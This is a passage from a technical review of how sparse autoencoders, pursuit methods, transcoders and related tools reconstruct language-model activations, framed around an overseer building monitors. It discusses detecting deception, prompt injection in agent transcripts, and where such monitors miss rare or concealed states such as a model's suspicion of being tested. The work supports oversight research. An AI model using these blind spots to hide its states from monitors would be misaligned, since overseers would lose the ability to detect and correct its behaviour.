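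The error comes from the first pick, and correcting the coefficients afterwards doesn't undo it. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen latents by least squares after each pick. Here it would keep the same two latents, with strengths of 2.5 and 0.5, which rebuild x exactly. The right pair also rebuilds x exactly, with strengths of 2 and 2. Both pairs have an L0 of 2, and the wrong pair has the lower L1 penalty because its strengths add up to 3 instead of 4.

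Refitting takes extra computation at every step. Gradient pursuit approximates it by moving the strengths of all the latents chosen so far a little way downhill. If W is the matrix whose columns are their directions and z lists their strengths, the update is

g = Wᵀr

new z = z + (‖g‖² / ‖Wg‖²) g

The fraction is the step length along g that lowers the error most. For the lease, gradient pursuit and matching pursuit take the same first two steps, because the remainder is still at right angles to the Quebec direction, so that latent's entry in g is zero. The methods differ from the third step on. Gradient pursuit also has to choose a latent before adjusting its strength, so it makes the same first mistake.

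Researchers can run any of these algorithms on an existing SAE by keeping its dictionary and ignoring its encoder. This is useful for diagnosis, because if pursuit reconstructs activations much better than the encoder does with the same number of latents, the encoder is the weak part. The extra computation is harder to justify for a live monitor. With 16,384 latents, 2,304 numbers per activation and 20 picks, recomputing every projection takes about 750 million multiplications per token, 20 times as many as a single encoder pass. As with TopK, the monitor can't skip the latents that the overseer doesn't care about.

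### Pursuit rebuilds better without detecting better

It is hard to check whether pursuit makes such mistakes in a real model, because nobody knows the model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many occur only when a more general one is present. They trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents. One was a matching pursuit SAE, which uses matching pursuit as its encoder while learning its dictionary.

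The matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance, but their latents were poor detectors of the features they matched best, and their directions were poorly aligned with the true ones. Matryoshka SAEs had the opposite pattern. Their reconstruction was poor, but they had the best detection, with an F1 score of about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.)

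Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, so that the same features overlapped more. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit was the only design that explained more variance, even though its detection and alignment got worse. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one that best matches an unrelated random vector typically explains a little under 2 percent of that vector's squared length. In 256 dimensions, it explains about 5 percent. Pursuit gets such a match at every step, so in a crowded space it can rebuild a good part of an activation from latents whose features are absent. An ordinary encoder is much less able to do this because it does not search the dictionary again to fit what remains.

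There is less evidence from real language models. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) states, citing the synthetic benchmark, that choosing latents one after another improves reconstruction of language-model activations but has not improved sparse probing, in which a probe may use only a few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Chanin's earlier language-model experiments, in which matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but scored poorly on the SAEBench test suite. The pattern is plausible and has a clear mechanism, but the evidence for it comes largely from one group.

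### Dictionaries of stored activations

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build a dictionary without training, using activations that the model has produced. They start with some common activations, then go through a body of text and try to rebuild each new activation from the dictionary by matching pursuit. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, they scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary. A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction.

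Building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1 percent of the text that training an SAE does. On GPT-2 small, a dictionary took 8 minutes on average to build, while an SAE took two to eight hours. Because the method needs less text and time, Leask and colleagues could build dictionaries for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters, when the largest models with openly available SAEs had 27 billion. They measured a dictionary's quality by how well the model still predicted text when the reconstruction replaced its activation. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally beat the original ReLU SAEs but not TopK ones, and on Gemma 2 2B it was substantially worse than the available SAEs.

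Every entry in the dictionary is labeled with the text and token that produced it. On the 70-billion-parameter model, an entry from the token "surprising" responds to words about surprise, but one from the token "a" responds most strongly to offers of help, particularly with students' homework. The text around that "a" was also about homework help, and the label doesn't show whether the token or its context matters. To find out, an overseer would have to look at the passages that activate the entry, just as with an SAE latent.

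The rule adds an activation to the dictionary when the error in reconstructing it from the existing entries exceeds a threshold. This is somewhat appealing for oversight, because even a rare activation can be added. But an activation that differs from the stored ones only in a small coordinate, like the deception coordinate in the three-coordinate example, produces too small an error to be added.

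### Choosing one fixed set

Alarms need a set of features that stays the same from one input to the next. Some overseers may prefer to skip the dictionary and monitor neurons, the individual units inside a layer, whose values the model computes anyway. The task is then to find the k neurons from which linear regression best predicts all the others. Trying every combination is hopeless, as there are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 neurons from 768. A greedy method adds one at a time. Let C be the covariance matrix of what the neurons chosen so far leave unpredicted. Adding neuron j lowers the error by

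(C₁ⱼ² + C₂ⱼ² + … + C_dⱼ²) / Cⱼⱼ

The method adds the neuron with the largest value, updates C and repeats.

The neuron that lowers the error most isn't always the one with the most variance. Suppose one neuron has a variance of 4 and is independent of the rest, while three others have a variance of 3 each and always move together. Picking the first would lower the error by 4, but picking any of the other three would lower it by 9, since it also predicts the other two. The method therefore favors neurons that many others duplicate, which is right for compression but only partly suits monitoring. If a signal affects many neurons, the method picks one of them early, but if a signal is confined to one low-variance neuron, the method picks that neuron last.

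With an SAE, an overseer can instead rank latents by how much the error rises when each is removed. If latent i has strength zᵢ and direction wᵢ of length 1, removing it from one reconstruction raises the squared error by

zᵢ² + 2zᵢ wᵢ·(x − x̂)

The second term is zero when the remainder is at right angles to wᵢ, so the average over many tokens is roughly the average of zᵢ². Rare latents therefore score much lower, even when they activate strongly. A latent that activates on half of all tokens with strength 1 scores 0.5, while one that activates on one token in 10,000 with strength 10 scores 0.01. Averaging only over the tokens where a latent is active would reverse the order, with scores of 1 and 100. Neither ranking is mathematically more correct. The first is suited to compressing ordinary text, but an overseer looking for rare misbehaviour probably wants something closer to the second.

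Duplicate latents cause a different problem. If two latents have the same direction and the overseer refits the remaining strengths after each removal, removing either one doesn't increase the reconstruction error, because the other can replace it. A ranking that tests each latent separately would put both at the bottom, even if removing both would lose an important feature. The overseer can avoid this by removing latents in sequence and ranking the rest again after each removal.

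### Rebuilding a known direction

Sometimes an overseer already has a direction and wants to know what it represents. The direction might be the weights of a probe, or a steering vector, which developers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Developers often compute a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation on one set of prompts from the mean on another, such as prompts with honest answers and prompts with dishonest ones. If a few labelled latents could reconstruct the vector, their labels would describe it, and the overseer could monitor those latents.

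Passing the steering vector through the SAE's encoder can mislead in two ways. First, the encoder is designed for whole activations and begins by subtracting a typical one, b. If b is (10, 10) and the steering vector is (1, 0), the encoder works on (−9, −10), so its output mostly reflects b. Second, a difference between two means can point away from a feature as well as towards one. If a vector increases honesty and decreases flattery, a latent for flattery should have a negative strength, but ReLU turns that into zero. An overseer can avoid both problems by encoding the two sets of activations first and then subtracting one set's average latent strengths from the other's.

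Matching pursuit with negative coefficients also avoids them because it works directly on the dictionary. But it can still choose the wrong latents, as it did for the lease. A steering vector of (2, 2) would look like a vector for Quebec court rulings.

A close match to a probe's direction can also be a poor match to its readings. Let p be the probe's direction, p̂ the version rebuilt from latents, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The average squared difference between their scores, on centred activations, is

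(p − p̂)ᵀ Σ (p − p̂)

so the missing part matters more where activations vary more. Suppose 98 percent of the squared length of p lies along a direction with variance 1, and the other 2 percent along an independent direction with variance 100. A rebuilt probe that keeps only the first part looks excellent, but it retains just a third of the variance in the original probe's scores. Given the enormous values that dominate the variance in many models, this is a realistic worry. Comparing the two probes' scores on real activations would reveal the problem immediately.

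### Choosing by labels or gradients

An overseer with labelled examples can ignore reconstruction and pick the latents whose average strength differs most between the two groups:

sⱼ = E[zⱼ | property present] − E[zⱼ | property absent]

SAEBench chooses latents this way for its sparse probing test. As Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues describe it, the test averages each latent over the tokens of a text, selects the 1 to 32 latents with the largest differences, and trains a logistic probe on them.

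The raw difference in averages depends on a latent's scale. A latent with a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 ranks above one with a difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the readings are normally distributed, the first has an AUROC of about 0.56, while the second has one of almost 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation corrects the order. The top latents may also all carry the same information, in which case the second- and third-ranked latents add little to the first.

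An overseer who has labels could also train a probe on the whole activation. The advantage of using a few latents instead is that a person can look up what each one responds to, and may notice if a supposed fraud detector actually responds to invoices.

Features can also be chosen using gradients. To first order, removing latent j changes an output F by −zⱼ(wⱼ·∇F), where ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to the activation. Latents for which this quantity is large in magnitude affect the output most, at least for small changes. Early monitors for image classifiers recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for correctly classified training images, and raised an alarm when a new image's pattern was too far from all the recorded ones. Wide layers had too many neurons for this, so developers applied the same gradient principle and monitored only the neurons to which the class score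 was most sensitive.

Picking features by their effect on the output is easier for a classifier, which has a few agreed outputs, than for a language model, where the overseer has to say which output matters. A state that the language model conceals may also hardly affect the next word. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues avoid choosing a particular output by averaging each direction's effect on the model's final layer over many texts. On Gemma 2 2B, they kept the 1,536 most influential directions out of 2,304. After this step, probes limited to a few coordinates did better on SAEBench at both layers they tested. On a broader collection of 113 datasets, the step made little difference at one layer and helped slightly at the other. They caution that a direction with little influence on average may still matter in particular contexts, and those may be the contexts an overseer cares about.

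### Names in GPT-2: 31 percent of the variance and perfect detection

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, compares selection by strength with selection by labels on one small task. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must complete it with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the last-token activations from 2,000 such prompts. The whole SAE has an FVE of 99.7 percent. Keeping only the strongest latent for each prompt gives an FVE of 25 percent, keeping the 10 strongest gives 84 percent, and keeping the 20 strongest gives 95 percent.

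Using the labels, Munigety then looked for latents that are much stronger when a particular name is the right answer than when it is the repeated name. The 15 most selective latents together explain only 30.7 percent of the variance, and the most selective one explains 3.4 percent. Ten of the 15 served as monitors, each for the name it responds to, and all ten had an AUROC of 1.00.

This is a clear case of good detection with a low FVE, but it is weaker evidence about selection by reconstruction than it first appears. The 20 strongest latents differ from prompt to prompt, while the 15 name latents are a fixed set, of which probably only one or two are strongly active on any prompt. Their 30.7 percent may therefore be more comparable to the 25 percent from the single strongest latent than to the 95 percent from the 20 strongest. The name latents also explain about 2 percent of the variance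 each, compared with 0.1 percent if all 1,024 latents contributed equally. A ranking by error increase, which Munigety did not test, might well have put them near the top.

The detection task was also easy, because each monitor only had to separate 50 prompts where its name was the answer from 200 where the name did not appear. Telling whether a name is the answer or the distractor would be harder and more useful. The latents' average strengths suggest that they would do this well, since they range from 30 to 52 when the name is the answer and from 0 to 7 when it is the distractor, but Munigety reports no AUROC for this task.

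Munigety also tested prompts with new places and objects, and prompts with a reworded sentence. The AUROC stayed at 1.00 in both tests, but at a fixed threshold the false alarm rate rose from 1 percent to 3 percent with the new words and 4 percent with the reworded sentence. AUROC depends only on how positives and negatives are ranked, so it can stay the same while all the scores rise and some negatives cross the threshold. In a cost calculation on a mixture of old and new prompts, a higher threshold caught 99 percent of cases with no measured false alarms, so the drift was easy to correct once examples of the new prompts were available.

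New names were a bigger problem. Munigety tried eight that were not in the SAE's training data, and none of the ten chosen latents responded most strongly to any of them. Three other latents did, one to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, one to Lucy and Emma, and one to Peter and Paul. The dictionary had latents for names in general, but using the labels to choose latents had picked out the ones for particular names. A monitor for fraud or deception could fail in the same way, by using latents for the kinds in its labelled examples and missing one that covers new kinds. GPT-2 small and its SAE are tiny by current standards, and the SAE was trained on only one kind of sentence, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

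### Choosing latents by how long they last

Luo and colleagues offer a way to choose latents that uses neither labels nor the size of a latent's contribution. In their Persistent SAE, each latent has a state h that decays over time and receives new activity a from the current token:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The decoder rebuilds the activation from these states. Training sets λ separately for each latent, raising it if carrying the latent forward helps rebuild later activations. This produces many fast latents, which respond to things like a phrase or a piece of code, and a few slow ones, which tend to follow the topic of a passage.

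The states have about 475 nonzero entries per token on Pythia-160M and 560 on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the FVE when Luo and colleagues gave each decoder only the strongest entries. For comparison, it includes BatchTopK, a TopK variant in which the number of active latents can differ between tokens.

| Entries read per token | Pythia, BatchTopK | Pythia, Persistent | Gemma, BatchTopK | Gemma, Persistent |
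|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| 40 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.729 | 0.718 |
| All | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.729 | 0.725 |

With 20 reads, the Persistent SAE reconstructs activations slightly worse, by 0.028 on Gemma, and with 40 reads most of the gap disappears. Hundreds of its entries hardly matter for reconstruction. An overseer who considered only reconstruction would have no reason to prefer it.

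Its advantage is that it helps an overseer choose which latents to monitor. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject from a fraction of the latents. Choosing the slowest latents first worked nearly as well as ranking them by how much their mean strength differed between subjects, which requires subject labels. Choosing the fastest first or choosing at random worked much worse.

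Luo and colleagues also tested the slow latents on prompt injection, the attack AgentDojo simulates, in which planted text hijacks an agent. The agent may act on the text hundreds of tokens after reading it, so a monitor should still detect the injection then. They used recorded runs of an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B and kept only failed attacks, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the harmful action. They replayed the runs through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text, and applied it without retraining up to 350 tokens later.

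At the end of the untrusted text, the fast latents and the ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signals. After that, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slowest 1 percent of latents kept a clearer signal. Choosing latents by their strength at the moment of injection would therefore have picked ones that soon stop being useful.

Memory in the states may not be the main reason. Luo and colleagues list five slow latents from Gemma as examples, with λ between 0.77 and 0.92. At those values a state loses half its strength in about three to eight tokens, so almost nothing from the planted text would remain after 350 tokens. Unless the probe relied on much slower latents, the same latents must have kept activating on later text, which Luo and colleagues suggest as part of the explanation. Some of that later text may have been the agent's own response to the planted instruction. The size of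 the probes may also have contributed, since the slow probe had 164 latents and the fast one had 8,192, which gave the fast probe more room to fit details of the one position where it was trained. Because Gemma was only reading a transcript, the test shows that slow latents can help a second model monitor an agent, but not that they would reveal an injection in the agent's own activations.

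## Rebuilding the activation, the model's output or its readable signals

Most of the methods so far bring the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original activation. Developers can instead aim for the model to produce the same output when the rebuilt vector replaces the original, or for a newly trained probe to recover the same signals from the rebuilt vector. A perfect reconstruction would meet all three goals, but when some information has to be lost, the best information to lose depends on the goal.

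### One activation, three scores

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first, x₁, follows a bell curve with variance 99, and the rest of the model ignores it. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1 with equal probability and decides the next word. The model gives "yes" a probability of 88 percent when x₂ is +1 and 12 percent when it is −1. Here are three ways to rebuild the vector (x₁, x₂):

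| Rebuilt vector | FVE | Model's output | What a new probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, 0) | 0.99 | Always 50 percent | x₁ only |
| (0, x₂) | 0.01 | Exact | x₂ only |
| (x₂, x₁) | −1 | Badly wrong | Both |

The last row swaps the coordinates, which loses no information, so a probe trained on the swapped vectors does as well as one trained on the originals. But the squared error is twice the total variance, and the model gets x₁ in place of x₂. Since x₁ is usually far from zero, the model now gives one word almost all the probability, and half the time it is the wrong word. A probe trained on the original vectors would also fail on the swapped ones, so readable signals only make sense as a target if the overseer can train a new probe.

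### Loss recovered and divergence

To measure the effect on output, researchers compare the model's loss on ordinary text with and without the reconstruction in place of the activation. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If L is the normal loss, L_rec the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_abl the loss when zeros or the mean replace the activation, then

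loss recovered = (L_abl − L_rec) / (L_abl − L)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction does no harm, and 0 means it is no better than deleting the activation.

This score is nearly always high because deleting an activation does so much damage, so the plain increase in loss is more informative. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, report a normal loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small and an increase of 0.145 with one ordinary SAE. If deletion made the model assign equal probability to each of its 50,257 tokens, the loss would be 10.8, and the SAE would score 98 percent. Yet an increase of 0.145 means that the typical probability of the right token falls by 13.5 percent. An SAE that increased the loss by twice as much would still score 96 percent.

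Loss also ignores what happens to all the other tokens. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and with the reconstruction it gives them 50, 10 and 40. If the first word is the actual next one, the loss hasn't changed at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does detect the change. For the original distribution P and the new one Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

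with the sum over all tokens t. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and here it is 0.42. In the two-coordinate example, dropping x₂ gives a divergence of 0.33 on every input, despite the FVE of 0.99.

### Errors of equal size with unequal effects

In March 2024, an interpretability researcher compared SAE errors on GPT-2 small with random errors of the same length. The SAE errors changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much. This suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model needed, and that lowering reconstruction error might not fix the problem.

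A less alarming explanation is that random errors are unusually harmless. For small errors, the divergence grows with the squared length of the part of the error that affects the output. Suppose the output depends equally on a tenth of the directions and ignores the rest. A random error has about a tenth of its squared length in those directions. If an SAE's error of the same length has three tenths there, it causes three times the divergence. Any error that varies in the same directions as real activations might also cause more divergence than a random one, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

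Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with a fairer baseline. They used the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. An earlier baseline had moved from the original activation towards a random one, which partly erases the original and so exaggerates the effect. On about two million tokens, Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors do much more damage than purely random ones. Most of this difference disappeared against the new baseline, though the amount varied by layer, with almost no difference left at layer 6.

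SAE errors are not especially harmful, but at layer 6 they did no less damage than a random mixture of realistic variation. They should have done less if training had taught the SAE to preserve what the model uses. The errors are also not random, since a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

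*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a more favourable result from a related test. It moves one activation gradually towards another and records where the model's response rises most steeply. Moving towards an SAE's reconstruction of the second activation gave almost the same result as moving towards the activation itself, with a small systematic shift. On the whole, the reconstructions therefore behave much like real activations, although their errors make the model's predictions somewhat worse.

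The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that errors of the same size could differ in their effect on GPT-2 by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. The gradient of the loss predicted the effect much better than size did, especially for small errors in later layers. From layer 3 onwards, the loss was also more sensitive to differences between real activations than to random directions with matching covariance. Lee and Heimersheim found little difference between the two when they made larger changes at layer 6, so it is not settled how much of this sensitivity covariance explains.

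### Training on the model's output

If the output is what matters, a developer can train on it directly. Braun and colleagues insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model during training and replace the squared error with the divergence:

loss = KL + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The model's weights stay fixed while the SAE trains. This loss doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the activation. In the two-coordinate example, using a latent to represent x₁ would not lower the loss.

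This freedom is also a risk, since the later layers might compute the same output in a different way. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that adds the squared error at all later layers, but not at the SAE's own layer, to the training loss. They compared both versions with an ordinary SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, choosing three SAEs that degraded the model's predictions by similar amounts.

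| Training target | Active latents per token | Increase in loss | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 0.145 | 26,000 |
| Output | 27.5 | 0.144 | 22,000 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | 15,000 |

With equal numbers of active latents, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45 percent of the amount the ordinary SAE did. This is a large benefit to an overseer who can read only a limited number of latents. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long because every step runs the rest of the model. But the extra computation doesn't explain the result, since giving the ordinary SAE twice the data or a wider dictionary barely helped.

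The version trained only on the output rebuilt the activations of every later layer much worse than the ordinary SAE did, and its latents varied between runs with different random seeds. Its latents might therefore describe a computation that the model can do but normally doesn't. Adding the later layers to the loss mostly fixed this, and the version trained that way is the better choice for most purposes. By the last layers, its errors were almost the same as the ordinary SAE's, and its latents were at least as easy to interpret.

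Lee and Heimersheim took latents that were inactive on a text, added their directions to the activation and measured how much the output diverged. Among SAEs with about 30 active latents per token, the latents trained end-to-end only on the output had the weakest effect, although one might expect such training to strengthen it. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these latents' directions are spread too evenly through the activation space. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. The experiment also didn't test the effect of removing latents from texts where they are active.

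Developers may not need to train end to end from the start. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Karvonen that a short final round of training on both divergence and squared error recovers much of the benefit with less compute. McDougall and colleagues gave a few of their Gemma Scope 2 SAEs a similar short final round.

### Using gradients to decide what to keep

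Gradients offer a cheaper compromise. Olmo and colleagues keep the squared error as the loss but change how a TopK autoencoder picks its latents. Instead of ranking them by strength alone, their gradient SAE ranks them by

scoreⱼ = zⱼ(1 + β|wⱼ·∇L|)

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation and β sets how much it counts. Suppose one latent has a strength of 5 and a gradient term |w·∇L| of 0.01, while another has a strength of 1 and a gradient term of 0.2. With β = 100 their scores are 10 and 21, so the weaker latent wins. The decoder then has to rebuild the activation from latents like that one.

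On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. With 32 active latents, 34 percent of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43 percent for TopK and 29 percent for end-to-end SAEs. The largest difference was in steering, where adding a latent's direction to the activation should make the words associated with that latent more likely. In gradient SAEs, the increase in probability was on average more than five times as large, and unrelated words changed less. The most influential latents were about equally strong in both designs, but gradient SAEs had fewer latents that had no effect.

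This selection rule is hard to use for live monitoring. The loss depends on the next token, which the model hasn't produced yet when it computes the activation, and each reading requires a backward pass through the later layers. An overseer could still run it on saved conversations, or use it only to choose which latents to monitor.

The same idea works for PCA. In *IMPACT* (Chowdhury, Asante and colleagues, 2025), a method for making language models smaller, each coordinate i gets a weight based on its average squared gradient:

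aᵢ² = (1 − η) E[gᵢ²] / ḡ + η

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to coordinate i, ḡ is the average of E[gᵢ²] over all coordinates, and η sets how much of the weight is the same for all of them. The method multiplies each centred coordinate by aᵢ, runs PCA and then undoes the scaling. In effect it replaces the covariance Σᵢⱼ by

Cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼΣᵢⱼ

and keeps the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues. Chowdhury and colleagues derive this from an upper bound on a mixture of squared error and squared change in loss.

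In the two-coordinate example, the whole gradient is on x₂, so the squared weights are η for x₁ and 2 − η for x₂. The weighted variances are 99η and 2 − η, and the method keeps x₂ only if η is below 0.02. The weights can differ more in a larger activation because they average 1 across coordinates. With 768 coordinates and the whole gradient still on x₂, any η below about 0.88 would keep x₂. An overseer could get importance weights this way without labels, as long as what they want to detect affects the loss.

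The weights apply to coordinates, though, not to arbitrary directions. If the output depends only on the difference between two coordinates, both have the same gradient size and get the same weight. If the coordinates usually rise and fall together, the method, like ordinary PCA, may keep their sum and drop their difference.

Chowdhury and colleagues used *IMPACT* to compress Llama 2 and CodeLlama models and compared the results with several other methods, including AFM, which picks components to preserve activations without weighting them by importance. At equal accuracy on school mathematics problems, *IMPACT* reduced the size of Llama 2-7B by up to 55.4 percent more than AFM, the best alternative. With weights stored in 8 bits, the *IMPACT* version solved 56.8 percent of the problems at 1.19 gigabytes, the AFM version solved 51.5 percent at 1.30 gigabytes, and the uncompressed model solved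 66 percent at 6.74 gigabytes. All the compressed models received further training, which can repair some of the damage, and nobody tested the components as monitors. Still, the results show that choosing components by unweighted variance is a poor way to preserve a model's mathematical ability.

### Rebuilding what a layer computes

Transcoders, which rebuild a layer's output from its input, usually replace an MLP, the part of a model that processes each token separately through a layer of neurons. For an input x,

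loss = ‖MLP(x) − b − z₁w₁ − … − z_m w_m‖² + sparsity penalty

Each latent therefore links a direction in the input to a direction in the output. Researchers can follow these links from layer to layer to draw a graph of how the model got from a prompt to its answer. The latents of an ordinary SAE do not directly provide such a graph.

The error is still a squared distance, so the same problem can return. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a much simpler method, which uses the MLP's own neurons and sets all but the strongest 50 or so to zero on each token. On Gemma 3 4B, this method's error was at first larger than the variance of the MLP's output. They then trained a single linear map to correct the result. The corrected neurons still had a much larger squared error than the transcoders, but caused a smaller divergence in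 the model's output. Further corrections reduced the squared error without reducing the divergence.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their linear map was trained partly to reduce the divergence and standard transcoders are not. A similar correction for the transcoders might narrow the gap.

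They also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. Comparing these responses, which form a matrix called the Jacobian, is a stricter test than comparing outputs on the same inputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder at layer 22 scored about 0.3. Latents that closely matched single neurons scored nearly as high by themselves, while the other latents together scored about 0.05. An overseer who used those other latents to predict the effect of a small change to the prompt could easily be wrong.

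Transcoders have an advantage for fine-grained concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained probes for 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the unit each probe selected was active on the phrase in its strongest example. This was true of 75.6 percent of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons, although the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988. An overseer who has to read and label units would prefer the transcoder, even though the neurons better preserve the model's output.

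### Preserving what a new probe can read

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs target the signals that a new linear probe can recover. Put n activations in the rows of a matrix X, and let y be a list of n labels or numbers to predict. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, makes the predictions K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. The same formula applied to the reconstructions gives K_X̂. The distortion for the task y is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

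distortion(y) = ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

Two reconstructions can have the same squared error but distort different tasks. Deshpande's example has two activations, (a, 0) and (0, a). One reconstruction makes the first vector slightly too long, and the other does the same to the second. Both have the same error, the same average distortion and one active latent per activation. Yet each distorts only the task of predicting a number for the activation it lengthens.

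To get a single score, a developer needs a prior, which says how much each task counts. The simplest prior treats every possible list of labels equally. Its effect is easiest to see without sparsity, when the reconstruction only has to choose which components to keep. For a component with variance v, leaving it out costs

- v in squared error
- (v / (v + λ))² in average distortion

With λ = 1, omitting the two coordinates of the earlier example adds 99 and 1 to the squared error, but only 0.98 and 0.25 to the distortion. Once a probe can read a component easily, more variance in that component adds almost nothing to the distortion from omitting it. But omitting a component with more variance always adds more distortion, so the order of the components stays the same, and PCA's choice is still the best when every task has equal weight.

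A prior that favours certain tasks can change the order. If tasks that depend on component i have weight ωᵢ, and the tasks line up with the components, the cost of omitting it becomes

ωᵢ(vᵢ / (vᵢ + λ))²

The method now selects the small coordinate if its tasks count about four times as much as those of the large one. With weighted squared error, the small coordinate would need a weight 99 times as large. Deshpande tested such a prior on artificial sparse data, where the protected tasks depended on weak features. It cut the median distortion on new combinations of those tasks from 0.176 to 0.133 without increasing squared error. The new tasks only combined signals that the prior already covered, so this doesn't show that the method protects signals the prior leaves out.

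The training loss combines squared error, relative distortion and sparsity. Low distortion alone would not be enough, because swapping or rotating the coordinates gives zero distortion but still breaks the model's output. For language models, Deshpande used the equal prior, which needs no labels. He trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 32 active per token, and the two SAEs in a pair differed only in the distortion term.

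On held-out activations, the new SAEs had 10.6 to 11.4 percent less distortion and very slightly lower squared error. About two thirds of a large set of random tasks improved noticeably, and about a tenth got worse. A stronger distortion term cut the distortion by 24 percent but raised the squared error by 7 percent.

These reconstructions reduced the average divergence in the model's output on ordinary text by 1 to 3 percent. But on the name-completion task that Munigety studied, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with them than with the ordinary SAE's reconstructions, a loss that the average over ordinary text had not revealed.

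Deshpande also checked whether the preserved signals were easier to read from a few latents. Using one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M and 113 labelled tasks, he trained probes restricted to five latents. Probes on the decoder-preserving SAE had an average AUROC 0.004 lower than probes on the ordinary one. Probes on the full set of latents showed almost no difference. A single pair is weak evidence of harm, but the results show no sign of a benefit. Keeping a signal readable from the whole vector evidently doesn't concentrate it in a few latents, where an overseer who can read only a few would need it.

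### What an overseer would have to want

Squared error suits an overseer who wants to list the features that make up most of the activation and is willing to measure a feature's importance by the variance it explains.

An overseer who wants to know why a model wrote what it did should give more weight to reconstructing the output. But training averages the divergence over ordinary text, so it can neglect states that rarely affect predictions. Suppose a hidden state matters on only one token in 10,000, and leaving it out causes a divergence of 5 on that token. Omitting it adds just 0.0005 to the average, so training does little to make an end-to-end SAE represent it. A suspicion of being tested that never affects predictions on ordinary text adds nothing. Braun and colleagues found a real direction with little influence on the output that the ordinary SAE represented faithfully and the end-to-end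 SAE trained on later layers did not. This omission is an improvement for explaining that model's predictions, but it could be a serious loss for detecting states that a model does not act on yet.

Preserving readable signals makes the most sense when an overseer doesn't yet know which probe to train. A company might store compressed activations from past conversations, discover a new kind of misuse a month later and want to search the old records for it. The search works if a linear probe can still find the signal, whether or not the model used it. But the equal prior gives the same weight to every possible labelling, and most labellings are meaningless. To give more weight to properties such as deception or fraud, the overseer needs labelled example tasks for them.

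## Descriptions in plain language scored by reconstruction

All the methods described so far produce numbers that someone then has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text instead. One language model describes an activation in English, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic researchers published the method in May 2026, and the company has used it in safety audits of its Claude models.

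### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of a word's embedding, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the passages, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 beforehand, and their main NLAs use activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

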